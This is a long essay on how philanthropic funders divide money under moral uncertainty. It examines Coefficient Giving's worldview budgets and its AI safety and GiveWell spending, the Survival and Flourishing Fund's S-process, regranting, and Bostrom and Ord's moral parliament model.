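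Redrawing the budgets this way would change where AI safety gets its money. Open Philanthropy noted in 2018 that reducing catastrophic risk by enough could be worth funding for the sake of people alive today, so AI safety work could in principle draw on both near-termist and longtermist budgets. Under Chappell's scheme, the more speculative projects would all compete for the long-shot budget, whether their supporters want to protect future generations or themselves.

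## How Coefficient Giving has divided its money

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder to have used worldview budgets. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Its published figures allow a rough comparison between what it once planned for AI safety and what it has done since.

### The plan in 2018 and the policy now

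In 2018 Open Philanthropy expected to recommend at least 50% of available capital for longtermist work, such as reducing risks from AI and pandemics or making war between major powers less likely. It also expected to recommend the 10% for straightforward charity, and the $50 million a year each for policy and science for at least five years. Farm animal welfare would get a substantial but unspecified amount. These targets could overlap, since a grant for pandemic research could count towards both science and longtermist work. Open Philanthropy warned that all of the targets might change dramatically.

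The 2018 update, written in the first person, leaned against the moral premise that usually supports longtermism, that it matters greatly whether huge numbers of happy people come into existence. But it gave a chance of "easily over 10%" of eventually deciding that preventing extinction is worth at least a trillion times more than a count of lives saved today would suggest. Ten percent of a trillion is 100 billion, so an ordinary expected-value calculation would have given longtermists nearly all the money. Open Philanthropy gave them about half, as a compromise between that result and a split in proportion to credence, and did not derive the figure from a formula.

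The list of worldviews has changed since then. Science had its own budget in 2018 only for practical reasons, but scientific and technological progress is now one of the four worldviews. Policy work is no longer listed separately. A worldview focused on global catastrophic risk has replaced the longtermist one. Coefficient Giving describes this work as preventing unlikely events that could cause extraordinary harm or permanently curtail humanity's potential. Supporting it does not require any view about the far future.

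The current policy gives no percentages or precise formula, so outsiders can't check a year's grants against a current target. The expectations from 2018 are the closest thing to such a target.

### What has gone to AI safety

In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger reported that the technical AI safety team gave $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. The organisation's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives larger AI totals because it also counts security and fieldbuilding (training people and building up organisations in the field).

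| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety team | $46 million | $157 million | No figure yet |
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by September |

AI and biosecurity, the second and third rows, received $416 million in 2025. That was about 40% of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed that year, somewhat less than the 50% that Open Philanthropy expected in 2018 to go to longtermist work. The comparison is loose because the AI total may leave out policy work, which its description doesn't mention. The 2018 figure was also a share of all the capital available over many years, so a single year can't confirm or refute it.

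The totals for AI and biosecurity count commitments, some of which cover several years. For example, Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical research lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

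AI giving grew faster in 2026 than Berger expected. In March, he wrote that it might not increase dramatically that year, because staff could do more good in the long run by helping to create new organisations. But in August alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. It had also simplified its approvals, so that a typical grant needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after a first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for him to start an institute.

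Coefficient Giving gives two main reasons for the urgency. It thinks transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy and society, may arrive within a few years. It also expects a wave of new philanthropic money and wants AI safety organisations to be large enough to use it well. These reasons concern facts and timing and don't depend on greater confidence in longtermism, so a large change in AI funding need not reflect a change in moral credences.

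### The billion dollars for GiveWell

In December 2025, Coefficient Giving set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) put this at a little over 10% of the year's expected giving and linked it to the straightforward charity budget of 2018. Seven months later, Coefficient Giving raised the sum to $1 billion. A 10% floor would require $1 billion only if total giving reached $10 billion.

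*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains that Coefficient Giving raised the amount mainly because much more money for global health seems likely to arrive soon, from Good Ventures and others. Once more donors are paying for similar programmes, the cheapest ways to save lives will already have funding, so a dollar should do more good now than later. Charities also need time to hire staff and enter new regions before they can use larger sums, and Good Ventures has long wanted to spend faster.

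Beliefs about AI also contributed. Coefficient Giving thinks that transformative AI, if handled safely, could make the world so much richer that there would be less need for global health aid, which is a reason to spend a fixed pot of global health money sooner. Its forecast about AI has therefore affected how fast it spends money on malaria nets and vaccines, even though the budgets are separate.

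To decide how much of the increase should go through GiveWell, Coefficient Giving compared the weakest grants each organisation would fund. It had lowered its bar for global health and wellbeing from about 2,000x to about 1,000x. At 1,000x, a dollar has to do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, which for a health programme means saving a year of healthy life for $100. Coefficient Giving estimated that this equals about 4.5x on GiveWell's scale. GiveWell's bar was 6x, so its weakest funded grants looked about a third better than Coefficient Giving's. Moving money to GiveWell would therefore do more good until the two bars were equal.

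On 30 November 2026, Coefficient Giving announced a further $3.5 billion, with $1.5 billion for GiveWell's core grantmaking in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria over 2027 and 2028 (Reid 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*). That brings the total for 2026 to 2028 to $4.5 billion. By the announcement, Coefficient Giving had funded about $373 million of grants on GiveWell's recommendation in 2026, leaving well over half of that year's $1 billion still to be granted.

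Much of the future money behind these plans depends on the value of AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported Berger's projection that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public as planned. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes the present increase as a "one-off surge" and future global health funding as about as likely to be much larger than expected as to be low or zero. If the money doesn't come, charities that expanded to prepare for it may have to shrink.

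Coefficient Giving also invests in some for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. In October 2026 it said it would give any equity it receives from them to a malaria charity (Against Malaria Foundation, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026). By default, neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures will then keep a financial interest in these companies, which helps keep Coefficient Giving's AI policy work independent. The shares will produce no cash for some time. If they become valuable, money that began as AI safety funding will pay for bed nets, for reasons unrelated to the balance between worldviews.

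### Whether the GiveWell money is worldview diversification

Coefficient Giving's own global health portfolio contains many risky grants for policy and research, most of which could fail. Berger sees GiveWell's safer and better-evidenced grants as a modest form of worldview diversification, and thinks this gives them some extra value even if they are slightly less cost-effective. Otis Reid, who leads the work on global health and wellbeing, instead thinks the cost-effectiveness estimates already capture the benefits.

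They differ over whether distrust of speculative evidence is part of a worldview or only a reason to mark down uncertain grants. In the first case, people who share that distrust should have a budget to spend by their own strict standards. In the second, staff can apply the discount and then fund whatever scores best.

The calculations follow the second approach. In 2025, Coefficient Giving's staff and GiveWell's researchers estimated the value of a sample of each other's grants. The two groups largely agreed about GiveWell's grants, but Coefficient Giving's estimates for its own grants were about three times as high as GiveWell's. Coefficient Giving gave both groups' opinions equal weight and raised the factor it uses to convert GiveWell's scores into its own units from 1.18 to 1.6.

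It had also learned that about 77% of the benefits of GiveWell's grants come through health, where it had previously assumed 50%. Because it values health 25% more highly relative to income than GiveWell does, this raised the grants' scores too. The two changes multiplied the scores by 1.6/1.18 ≈ 1.36 and (1 + 0.25 × 0.77)/(1 + 0.25 × 0.5) ≈ 1.06, which together raised them by 44%.

Open Philanthropy itself objected to this kind of averaging in 2018, and GiveWell remains wary of it. GiveWell gives these comparisons less weight than Coefficient Giving does because estimates for speculative work depend heavily on assumptions that nobody can make with confidence.

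The size of the commitment fits Reid's account better. Berger claims only a modest extra value for diversification, which might justify a slightly larger grant but could hardly justify an increase from $175 million to $1 billion. The funding bars and the wish to spend faster explain far more of the increase. GiveWell's share therefore comes mostly from maximising on one scale within global health, which is close to the "default approach".

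Berger writes that Coefficient Giving has historically tried to make the last dollar do equal good within each cause and "sometimes across cause areas". Comparing causes requires a shared scale, which may not exist, according to the policy on worldviews. Berger also mentions some remaining "zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds". The tension is easier to manage for now because nearly every fund has a bigger budget in 2026, so staff can expand one without cutting another.

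### One budget for nearly all AI work

Almost all the AI safety money comes from the global catastrophic risk budget. The main exception, which is small, is the global health team's invitation for proposals on what transformative AI would mean for its own field. So Coefficient Giving uses worldviews to decide how much AI safety receives compared with malaria or caged hens, but not to divide the AI money between people whose moral views give them different hopes and fears about AI.

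This goes back to Open Philanthropy's 2018 decision to merge the human-centric and animal-inclusive versions of longtermism. It thought that a single measure, the odds of civilisation reaching "a highly enlightened, empowered, and robust state", would serve both. That may be true for pandemic preparedness, but it is less clear for AI, because an animal advocate might want to fund work on how AI systems treat animals even though that work barely affects whether civilisation survives.

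Suffering-focused donors have no budget of their own either. Open Philanthropy considered someone who would devote everything to reducing the chance of a vast future full of suffering, but it judged this a much narrower target than preventing extinction. A suffering-focused donor could agree and still want some of the AI money for it. Under a proportional split, that donor would not lose their whole share just because the goal is difficult.

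Merging worldviews does little harm when their supporters would fund the same grants. But supporters of four moral views reached four different verdicts on the alignment grant in the first section, even though they agreed about the facts. When there is only one AI budget, the staff who run it have to settle such disagreements by their own judgement.

Those staff do hedge, but mainly over facts. Berger writes that Coefficient Giving has no single theory of how to make AI go well, so it spreads its bets and supports work that "seems robustly good across many different futures". This resembles the unanimity screen, with possible futures in place of moral views. In the notation used earlier, a scenario screen would pass project x if

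V(x, s) − V(b, s) > 0 for most plausible futures s,

where b is again the baseline of doing nothing. There is only one V here, so the project has to look good in many futures by the standards of a single moral view. Berger's wording is also looser than either rule, since "many" futures is a much weaker test than all of them.

A project can pass one screen and fail the other. Alignment research might help whether transformative AI arrives in two years or in twenty, which makes it robust across scenarios, but a suffering-focused critic would still object that humanity's survival may lead to more suffering. People of every moral view might welcome a plan for responding to an AI emergency in 2028, yet it would be useless if AI progress turned out to be slow.

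Coefficient Giving also funds work for particular scenarios. A team under Claire Zabel concentrates on what to do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years, while the other AI teams hedge across a range of possible arrival dates. A project can therefore get money even if it would help in only one scenario, which makes the overall approach closer to a diversified portfolio than to a screen for projects that help in every scenario.

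### What the donor would not fund

In 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of sub-causes and would not, by default, expand into new causes in the near term. The cuts were less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It said that working on so many strategies had stretched its leaders too thin, and that it wanted to concentrate on the ones they felt more committed to. Good Ventures made the decision itself rather than leaving it to Open Philanthropy's staff. It said the decision did not reflect the value of the work, and acknowledged that it was very likely leaving significant opportunities unfunded.

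The announcement did not name the sub-causes. In the forum discussion *An update from Good Ventures*, one participant listed wild animals, all invertebrates including farmed shrimp, gene editing, and digital minds, which are AI systems that might be conscious or have interests that matter morally. Open Philanthropy's leadership confirmed that staff had wanted to explore digital minds as a new focus area and that Good Ventures did not plan to fund it. The total for farm animal welfare stayed the same, so money that would have gone to shrimp or insects went to other farm animal work.

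Moskovitz explained more fully in the discussion that grants take a donor's time and energy and attract criticism, as well as using money, and that these burdens are harder to bear without conviction. Moskovitz had thought about insect welfare for a long time without being convinced, and preferred that somebody who felt strongly about it "take the wheel". The sums were small, but the number of such areas kept growing, and Moskovitz had deferred to the staff for a long time "until it became too much". Another participant wondered why digital minds should take so much more of a donor's attention than technical AI safety. The most likely answer seems to be conviction, since Moskovitz found causes harder to support without it.

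This was a greater use of the donor's power than the 2018 plan described. The plan let the people behind Good Ventures make the final decision on how to divide money between buckets. In 2024 they largely kept that division but ruled out some ways of spending the money within buckets. Open Philanthropy's animal welfare staff had the same budget as before, but could no longer spend all of it by the standards of an animal-inclusive worldview. If insects can suffer, their enormous numbers might make them one of the best causes by those standards.

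Donors can reasonably decide what happens to their own money, and no theory of moral uncertainty obliges them to adopt their advisers' credences. But in practice, their control means that a grant from a worldview budget needs both the support of staff who apply that worldview's standards and a donor willing to defend it. The donor effectively has a veto, which most affects the unusual causes that a separate budget might otherwise protect.

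Other funders replaced part of the lost money. The Navigation Fund, a new foundation, made a non-binding commitment to support the affected animal welfare groups with recurring grants through 2026. According to *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape*, Open Philanthropy had been giving Wild Animal Initiative $2 million a year, about half the charity's budget. The Navigation Fund planned to give the charity about $1 million for the second half of 2026, after its last Open Philanthropy grant ended. The fund also offered New York University's wild animal programme about $200,000 a year for another year and a half. Wild Animal Initiative still expected substantial cuts, probably to its grants for academic researchers, because it could not count on the support continuing.

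The research group Rethink Priorities had a similar experience. A contributor to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures...* reported that the Navigation Fund would keep the group's work on insect welfare going through 2026, but that its other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. More speculatively, the contributor thought the group had also lost significant funding for research on digital sentience.

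In October 2025, Open Philanthropy's leadership said that Good Ventures was again open to recommendations for funding work on digital minds, and would consider a wider range of grants for right-of-centre AI policy, case by case. Longview's *Request for Proposals*, which closed in July 2026, also offered grants for applied work on digital minds, typically $50,000 to $2 million, and research fellowships. The funding gap was therefore temporary for digital minds, whereas wild animal groups were still looking for a lasting replacement when the Navigation Fund stepped in.

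After the 2024 decision, Open Philanthropy's leadership called its heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk, particularly for work on global catastrophic risks. The organisation has since looked for more donors. Money from sources other than Good Ventures more than doubled in 2025 to over $200 million, around a fifth of the total. A single refusal is now less damaging, because staff can take a rejected project to another donor. But donors can also choose which of Coefficient Giving's funds to support. As more of them do so, the balance between worldviews will depend more on which causes attract donors and less on how plausible staff find each worldview.

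## Giving each adviser a share: the Survival and Flourishing Fund

A donor can divide money among people who disagree instead of among worldviews. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and an early large donor to AI safety, does this through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. For each grant round, the fund recruits about a dozen evaluators, called recommenders, who each direct part of Tallinn's money. In 2025 the fund recommended about a twelfth as much money for AI work as Coefficient Giving committed to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding.

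### How the S-process works

The fund calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process", because software simulates what would happen if Tallinn deferred to the recommenders in different proportions. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes the main steps.

Recommenders read the applications and draw a curve for each applicant. The curve shows how valuable they think the first dollar would be and how quickly the value of further dollars falls. They then discuss the applications and revise their curves. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how valuable it would be to let each of them direct a first dollar, a second, and so on.

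The software allocates the money in small steps. At each step, it picks the recommender whose next dollar Tallinn values most and gives the money to the applicant that recommender currently ranks highest. Tallinn can adjust the final amounts and make grants that the process did not recommend.

Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, each direct $200,000. Three applicants can each use up to $200,000, and the table shows how much each recommender values the first and second $100,000 given to each applicant.

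| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment lab | 9, then 6 | 3, then 2 |
| AI policy group | 8, then 5 | 4, then 3 |
| Research on preventing suffering in AI systems | 0, then 0 | 6, then 5 |

Ana and Ben take turns spending $100,000 at a time. Ana funds the lab and Ben funds the suffering research. In the second round, Ana funds her best remaining option, the policy group, which she scores at 8. Ben's is another $100,000 for the suffering research, which he scores at 5, so he funds that. The suffering research ends up with $200,000, twice as much as either of the others, although Ana thinks it is worthless. It would fail both a majority vote and a strict unanimity screen. If the funder averaged the two sets of scores and funded the options with the highest averages, the lab and the policy group would get all the money.

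If Ben multiplied all his scores by ten, the S-process would fund the same projects, because it uses his scores only to rank his own options. Under averaging, the same change would raise funding for the suffering research from nothing to $200,000. Giving people shares therefore avoids having to put different people's scores on one scale.

The fund does use averaging for a small part of the money. It adds an imaginary recommender, the "Synthetic Mean Recommender", whose curves average everyone's, weighted to give each person equal influence. In 2025 it directed $3.58 million, about a tenth of the total. Its largest grant was $676,000 for FAR AI, a technical research organisation. That was nearly three times what the human recommenders gave FAR AI combined. Probably many of them liked FAR AI but few put it at the top of their lists.

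### The 2025 and 2026 rounds

In 2025 the fund recommended $34.33 million, more than the $10–20 million it had expected. Of this, $9.71 million was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, sorted the recipients by their recent work and estimated that $29.4 million, or 86%, went to AI. The share could be from 82% to 89%, depending on how one counts organisations that work on several causes.

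The fund says its system favours projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over projects that excite everyone. The 2025 results fit this. The recommenders worked in three groups, called tracks, and about a third of the listed grants got all their money from one track. The suffering-focused Center on Long-Term Risk got $200,000 although the largest track gave it nothing. Ovelle Bio, a fertility company, got $667,000 although at least two recommenders publicly disendorsed the grant. If the fund required unanimous approval, one such objection would probably have stopped it.

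The table compares the last two completed rounds with the fund's plans for 2026. The 2024 figures come from the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $11.78 million | $14.97 million | $10–20 million |
| Freedom Track | $3.29 million | $13.99 million | $2–4 million |
| Fairness Track | $2.26 million | $1.80 million | $2–4 million |
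| Synthetic Mean Recommender | $1.69 million | $3.58 million | No separate estimate |
| Three theme rounds | Not run | Not run | $6–12 million |
| Total | $19.01 million | $34.33 million | $20–40 million |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund scheduled the main results for September 2026 and the theme rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, for the end of November. The eventual total may be higher than planned, because every general round since the start of 2023 has exceeded the top of its estimate, according to the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The share for AI could fall, since the theme rounds account for about 30% of the planned money and do not require a connection to AI.

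### Separate recommenders for freedom and fairness

The fund created its Freedom and Fairness Tracks in 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process Tracks* (2026) defines a fair society as one where people's prospects don't depend on morally irrelevant accidents that society could correct for. In a free society, individuals and groups can pursue their aims without arbitrary interference from those in power. The fund thinks both values would benefit everyone, but that a process looking for bipartisan consensus may neglect them because one tends to attract the political left and the other the right. It therefore gives each value three recommenders committed to it, while the Main Track has six.

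The Fairness Track has funded work that the other recommenders did not. In 2024 it gave $365,000 to Emma Pierson's research at the University of California, Berkeley, and $326,000 to Brown University's AI Governance Lab. In 2025 it gave $195,000 to the AI & Democracy Foundation and $170,000 to Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell. None of the four received anything from the other tracks in those rounds.

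The Freedom Track's largest grants in 2025 look much more like ordinary AI safety funding. They included $1.56 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, and $749,000 for a technology and security centre at the RAND Corporation. Across all tracks, applicants who had flagged only freedom received $1.11 million, and those who had flagged both values received $10.71 million. The Freedom recommenders gave out $13.99 million, so more than $2 million of it must have gone to applicants who had not flagged freedom. The fund acknowledged that the tracks meant less than before because recommenders had crossed the boundaries between them so often.

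The Freedom recommenders also directed nearly eight times as much money as the Fairness recommenders, although the fund had planned the same budget for both. Tallinn decides how much each recommender directs, so the most likely reason is that he trusted some of the Freedom recommenders more. People who care about freedom may think something else is more urgent, so giving them a budget doesn't guarantee that they will spend it on freedom.

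The theme rounds are closer to worldview budgets, since each has its own applicants and specialist recommenders. When the fund announced the animal welfare round, it wrote that it was highly confident that animals are sentient. It added that how people treat animals now may influence how AI systems treat all sentient life. The round could therefore support work on AI and animals that might struggle to compete for money from Coefficient Giving's AI budget.

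### Who the recommenders are

A moral view can direct money only if someone who holds it is invited to be a recommender. The fund and the funder draw up the list of candidates together, and the funder sets each recommender's share. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a critique by one of the 2026 recommenders, calls several of that year's picks for recommender predictably bad. Tallinn could give bad recommenders a small share or none, but the critic still expects the choice of recommenders to matter a lot.

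The fund changes its recommenders between rounds, and the special tracks and theme rounds bring in people it might not otherwise invite. But Nell Watson, Irene Solaiman and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz all served in both 2024 and 2025. Similarity among recommenders matters more here than on an ordinary committee, where one good argument can change the group's decision. If ten of twelve recommenders with equal shares have the same outlook, those ten direct five-sixths of the money.

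Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in such a small field. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, served on the Main Track in 2025, when the institute received $1.61 million. Only $46,000 of this came from the Main Track, which is somewhat reassuring, although recommenders also influence one another through discussion. The fund publishes each track's grants and the names of recommenders who agree to be identified, so outsiders can look for overlaps. It also lets recommenders publish their scores. But three of the twelve recommenders in 2025 stayed anonymous, so outsiders can't check whether they had conflicts.

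Recommenders can also gain by misreporting their views. Suppose Ben really values the policy group's first $100,000 at 7 instead of 4. If he reports this honestly, he funds the policy group and then the suffering research, while Ana puts both of her payments into the lab. He values this result at 7 + 6 + 3 + 2 = 18. If he reports only 4, Ana pays for the policy group and he can spend everything on the suffering research. He values that result at 7 + 6 + 5 + 3 = 21.

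Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, accepts that people can game the system somewhat, but thinks they can't do it without being obvious, and credits the fund with shutting out those who try. That probably works against crude exaggeration. It is less clear how anyone would notice Ben's lie, since a 4 is an ordinary rating to give a policy group.

Lack of time may be a more serious problem than dishonesty. The 2026 recommenders each had a nominal 30 hours to review over 200 applications, or about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz spent far longer, sometimes several times the allotted hours, and still could not keep track of all the applications. The fund requires recommenders to at least skim every eligible application, and the 2026 critic complained that they had no good way to divide the work. Letting them specialise would produce better-informed judgements, but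 fewer people would know enough about each project to disagree.

### Regranting and Lightcone Commons

Regranting is a simpler way to divide judgement, in which a donor gives individuals their own budgets and lets them choose the grants. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's version, Speculation Grants, the fund gives budgets to "speculators", who can approve money for an applicant before the main round finishes. Approval also guarantees the applicant a place in the round. In the past, over 95% of the applications that recommenders evaluated had a speculator's approval.

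If the recommenders later choose a smaller amount, the applicant keeps the speculator's larger grant. In 2025, for instance, the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute got $235,000 through Speculation Grants, while the recommenders settled on $85,000. But the fund adjusts speculators' budgets after later rounds, which gives speculators a reason to predict what recommenders will like. This may discourage the unusual bets that independent budgets would otherwise allow.

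Lightcone Infrastructure, which helped develop the S-process software, has used the same idea elsewhere. *Launching Lightspeed Grants* announced a 2023 programme with about five evaluators and Tallinn as its main funder. The programme organised $9.62 million of grants. In 2026 Lightcone opened the method to many donors at once through Lightcone Commons, which has decided its first round. Mowshowitz, who signed up as an evaluator, reported that the organisers expected that round to involve about $20 million.

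Donors on the platform can choose their own grants or defer to any mix of evaluators. If two donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving that round. For a $400,000 project, a donor giving $3 million would pay $300,000 and a donor giving $1 million would pay $100,000. This reduces the temptation to wait for somebody else to pay. Evaluators do not have to consider every application. They normally earn 2% of the money they direct, which pays for careful work but also rewards them for having opinions that donors like.

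### People in place of moral views

Unlike someone setting up a moral parliament, Tallinn never has to say how plausible total utilitarianism is, or list the views that should be represented. But the difficulty of counting views arises again when the fund invites advisers. If it invites three with much the same outlook and Tallinn trusts them equally, that outlook gets three shares, even if he finds it no more plausible than a view with one supporter.

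Recommenders' scores also reflect much more than a project's moral value, including their judgments of whether it would work, whether the team is competent and whether another donor would pay for it. Mowshowitz complains that a single figure for the value of a dollar has to reflect many conflicting considerations. When Ana gives the suffering research a zero, an observer can't tell whether she cares little about suffering in AI systems or has met the researchers and found them careless.

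As a result, the S-process protects minority opinions about facts as well as morals. If two recommenders have the same values but disagree about how soon transformative AI will arrive, each still spends their own share. Under its 2018 approach, Open Philanthropy would have averaged their probabilities. Separate shares make more sense if both have good reasons they can't easily put into numbers, and less if one of them has just missed some evidence.

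The recommenders also never have to reach a joint decision. They can try to persuade one another, but nobody can outvote a colleague or offer to drop one grant in return for another. One recommender could fund a campaign to pause AI development while another funds a group that opposes it, and only Tallinn could stop the two grants from cancelling out.

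## Moral parliaments

The delegates in a moral parliament have to reach a joint decision, unlike the recommenders in the S-process. Bostrom thought of the idea in 2006, developed it with the philosopher Toby Ord, and sketched it in a 2009 blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*

The post begins with the difficulty of fitting moral uncertainty into ordinary decision theory. Many moral theories deny that people should always maximise expected value, so a rule that maximises it already favours some theories over others. Even theories that endorse maximising, such as total and average utilitarianism, are hard to combine because they maximise different quantities.

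In Bostrom's parliament, each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates bargain for support on various issues before they vote, and the person does whatever they decide. Suppose someone has 90% credence in egoism, the view that people should serve only their own interests, and 10% in total utilitarianism. The egoists get their way on most things, but the utilitarians can trade their influence on everyday matters for support on the issue they care about most. Bostrom thought this person might give part of their income to research on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its long-term potential, and otherwise live selfishly. Under My Favourite Theory, the same person would give nothing, while under MEC they could easily have to give nearly everything.

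Bostrom presented the moral parliament as a metaphor that was probably not exactly right. Newberry and Ord developed it more fully in 2021. They give each percentage point of credence one seat, for a total of 100, and allow a larger parliament when credences include fractions of a point.

### Voting as though by lottery

In an ordinary parliament, a party with 51 of 100 seats can ignore everyone else. Newberry and Ord try to prevent this with proportional-chances voting. Each delegate casts one vote on each motion, and an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Before voting, delegates can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to support a compromise.

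Few people would want to make real decisions this way, because the lottery would sometimes pick an option that almost everyone opposes. So the delegates believe there will be a lottery, but the option with the most votes wins. Members of a real parliament would eventually notice, but these delegates are imaginary and need never find out. Bostrom's post already included this trick.

Their false belief gives the majority a reason to bargain. Suppose view A has 60 seats, view B has 40, and there are three options.

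| | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A's favourite | 10 | 0 |
| B's favourite | 0 | 10 |
| Compromise | 8 | 7 |

If A's delegates knew that the option with the most votes would win, they would vote for their favourite and leave B with nothing. Because they expect a lottery, they value a contest between the two favourites at only 0.6 × 10 = 6, and B's delegates value it at 0.4 × 10 = 4. Both sides prefer the compromise, so all 100 delegates vote for it and it wins.

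Newberry and Ord say that this version still protects minorities, but it does so only when a good compromise exists. If the best compromise is worth 5 to each side, A's delegates will prefer the lottery. Everyone then votes for their own favourite, and A's favourite wins with 60 votes. B's delegates had no chance of winning, though they believed they had a 40% chance. This could easily happen with a motion on whether to support a pause in AI development, since a halfway measure might satisfy nobody.

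Newberry and Ord illustrate the parliament with a dinner order. Kira can have pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry, listed from most to least enjoyable for her. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% in a view that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% in one that counts all animals, and 20% in a rule against ever eating pork. My Favourite Theory recommends the pie. Choosing the dish most likely to be permissible leads to the linguine, which views with a combined credence of 50% allow. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on the curry, because 60 delegates strongly oppose the pie and ten strongly oppose the clams, while none strongly oppose the lentils. This prediction is a guess, since the example doesn't specify how strong each view's preferences are.

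They expect MEC to choose the curry too, but the two methods can disagree about compromises. Suppose option A scores 10 on one theory and 1 on another, option B scores 1 and 10, and option C scores 5 on both. MEC never picks C, because A or B always has a weighted average of at least 5.5. If C scores 6 on both, MEC picks it only if each theory has between 44% and 56% of the weight. Newberry and Ord count this against MEC, since A and B are each barely acceptable on one of the theories. A defender of MEC could answer that C, with a score of 5 on both, is worse on average. The example will mainly persuade people who already want a compromise that is acceptable on every theory.

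The parliament has a clearer advantage over MEC when the stakes are enormous according to one view. A religion with one seat keeps one seat, however terrible its hell is supposed to be. Its delegate can use all their bargaining power on the issue that matters most to the religion, but can't control every decision.

### Who sets the agenda

Newberry and Ord leave the choice of motions to common sense. They would convene the parliament when something morally important is at stake and the options are reasonably clear. A funder would have to be more precise, because it could hold a vote on every grant, each year's budget, or everything it will ever fund.

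A moral parliament that votes on one grant at a time will miss some good trades. Suppose views A and B have 50 seats each. Deciding the first grant is worth 10 to A and 1 to B, while deciding the second is worth 1 to A and 10 to B. If their delegates compromise halfway on each grant, each view gets 5.5. If the delegates consider the grants together, A's can decide the first and B's the second, and each view gets 10. Sempere found the same kind of waste in fixed worldview budgets.

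Newberry and Ord accept that a parliament that decides issues separately can make a series of choices that every theory ranks below some other series. Voting once on everything would avoid this problem, but nobody could work out what the parliament would decide. For a funder, voting on an annual budget seems a sensible compromise, because it allows trades between grants and is still simple enough for people to think through.

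The order of the votes can also determine the result. Newberry and Ord describe three theories that each have a third of the seats and rank three options in a cycle, so that each option loses to one of the others in a majority vote. Here the options are AI safety research, AI policy and animal welfare.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | Research | Policy | Animals |
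| Theory 2 | Policy | Animals | Research |
| Theory 3 | Animals | Research | Policy |

Two-thirds of the delegates prefer research to policy, two-thirds prefer policy to animals, and two-thirds prefer animals to research. If the parliament takes a majority vote between two options and then puts the winner against the third, the option that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the outcome.

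Newberry and Ord call this kind of inconsistency a major theoretical defect, but consider it almost necessary to avoid fanaticism. They cite Nick Beckstead's proof that every method for handling uncertainty about facts is too reckless about small chances of huge gains, too timid, or inconsistent between choices.

### Splitting one view into several

Under My Favourite Theory, egoism won when someone split their 90% credence in utilitarianism among ten variants. The parliament handles that case better because, as Newberry and Ord point out, 90 delegates for utilitarianism have the same effect as nine for each of ten variants, provided that all the variants recommend the same thing.

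The imaginary lottery can work against variants that want slightly different things. Suppose a longtermist view has 40 seats and two versions of a suffering-focused view have 35 and 25. Each version values its own favourite project at 10, the other version's favourite at 9 and the longtermists' favourite at 0. Together they have 60 seats, enough to win. But the smaller group believes that voting for the larger group's project would leave the chance of getting one of the two suffering-focused projects at 60% and remove any chance of getting its own favourite. The larger group reasons the same way, so they vote separately and the longtermists win with 40 votes.

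Delegates who knew how the parliament actually counted votes would have voted together. The two groups could also avoid the problem by finding a joint project that both value at 9.6 or more, since a 60% chance of that would be better for both than voting separately. Splitting therefore matters less in a parliament than under My Favourite Theory or a unanimity screen with a cut-off, but it can still change the result.

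### An incomplete design

A common complaint is that the model leaves too much open. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls it under-specified and proposes that readers work out the details together. Newberry and Ord describe it as a family of possible methods. The family can include rivals to the model, such as My Favourite Theory, where the largest party decides everything, and MEC, where delegates honestly score every option and the highest total wins, with no deals allowed. The framework therefore doesn't determine which method to use.

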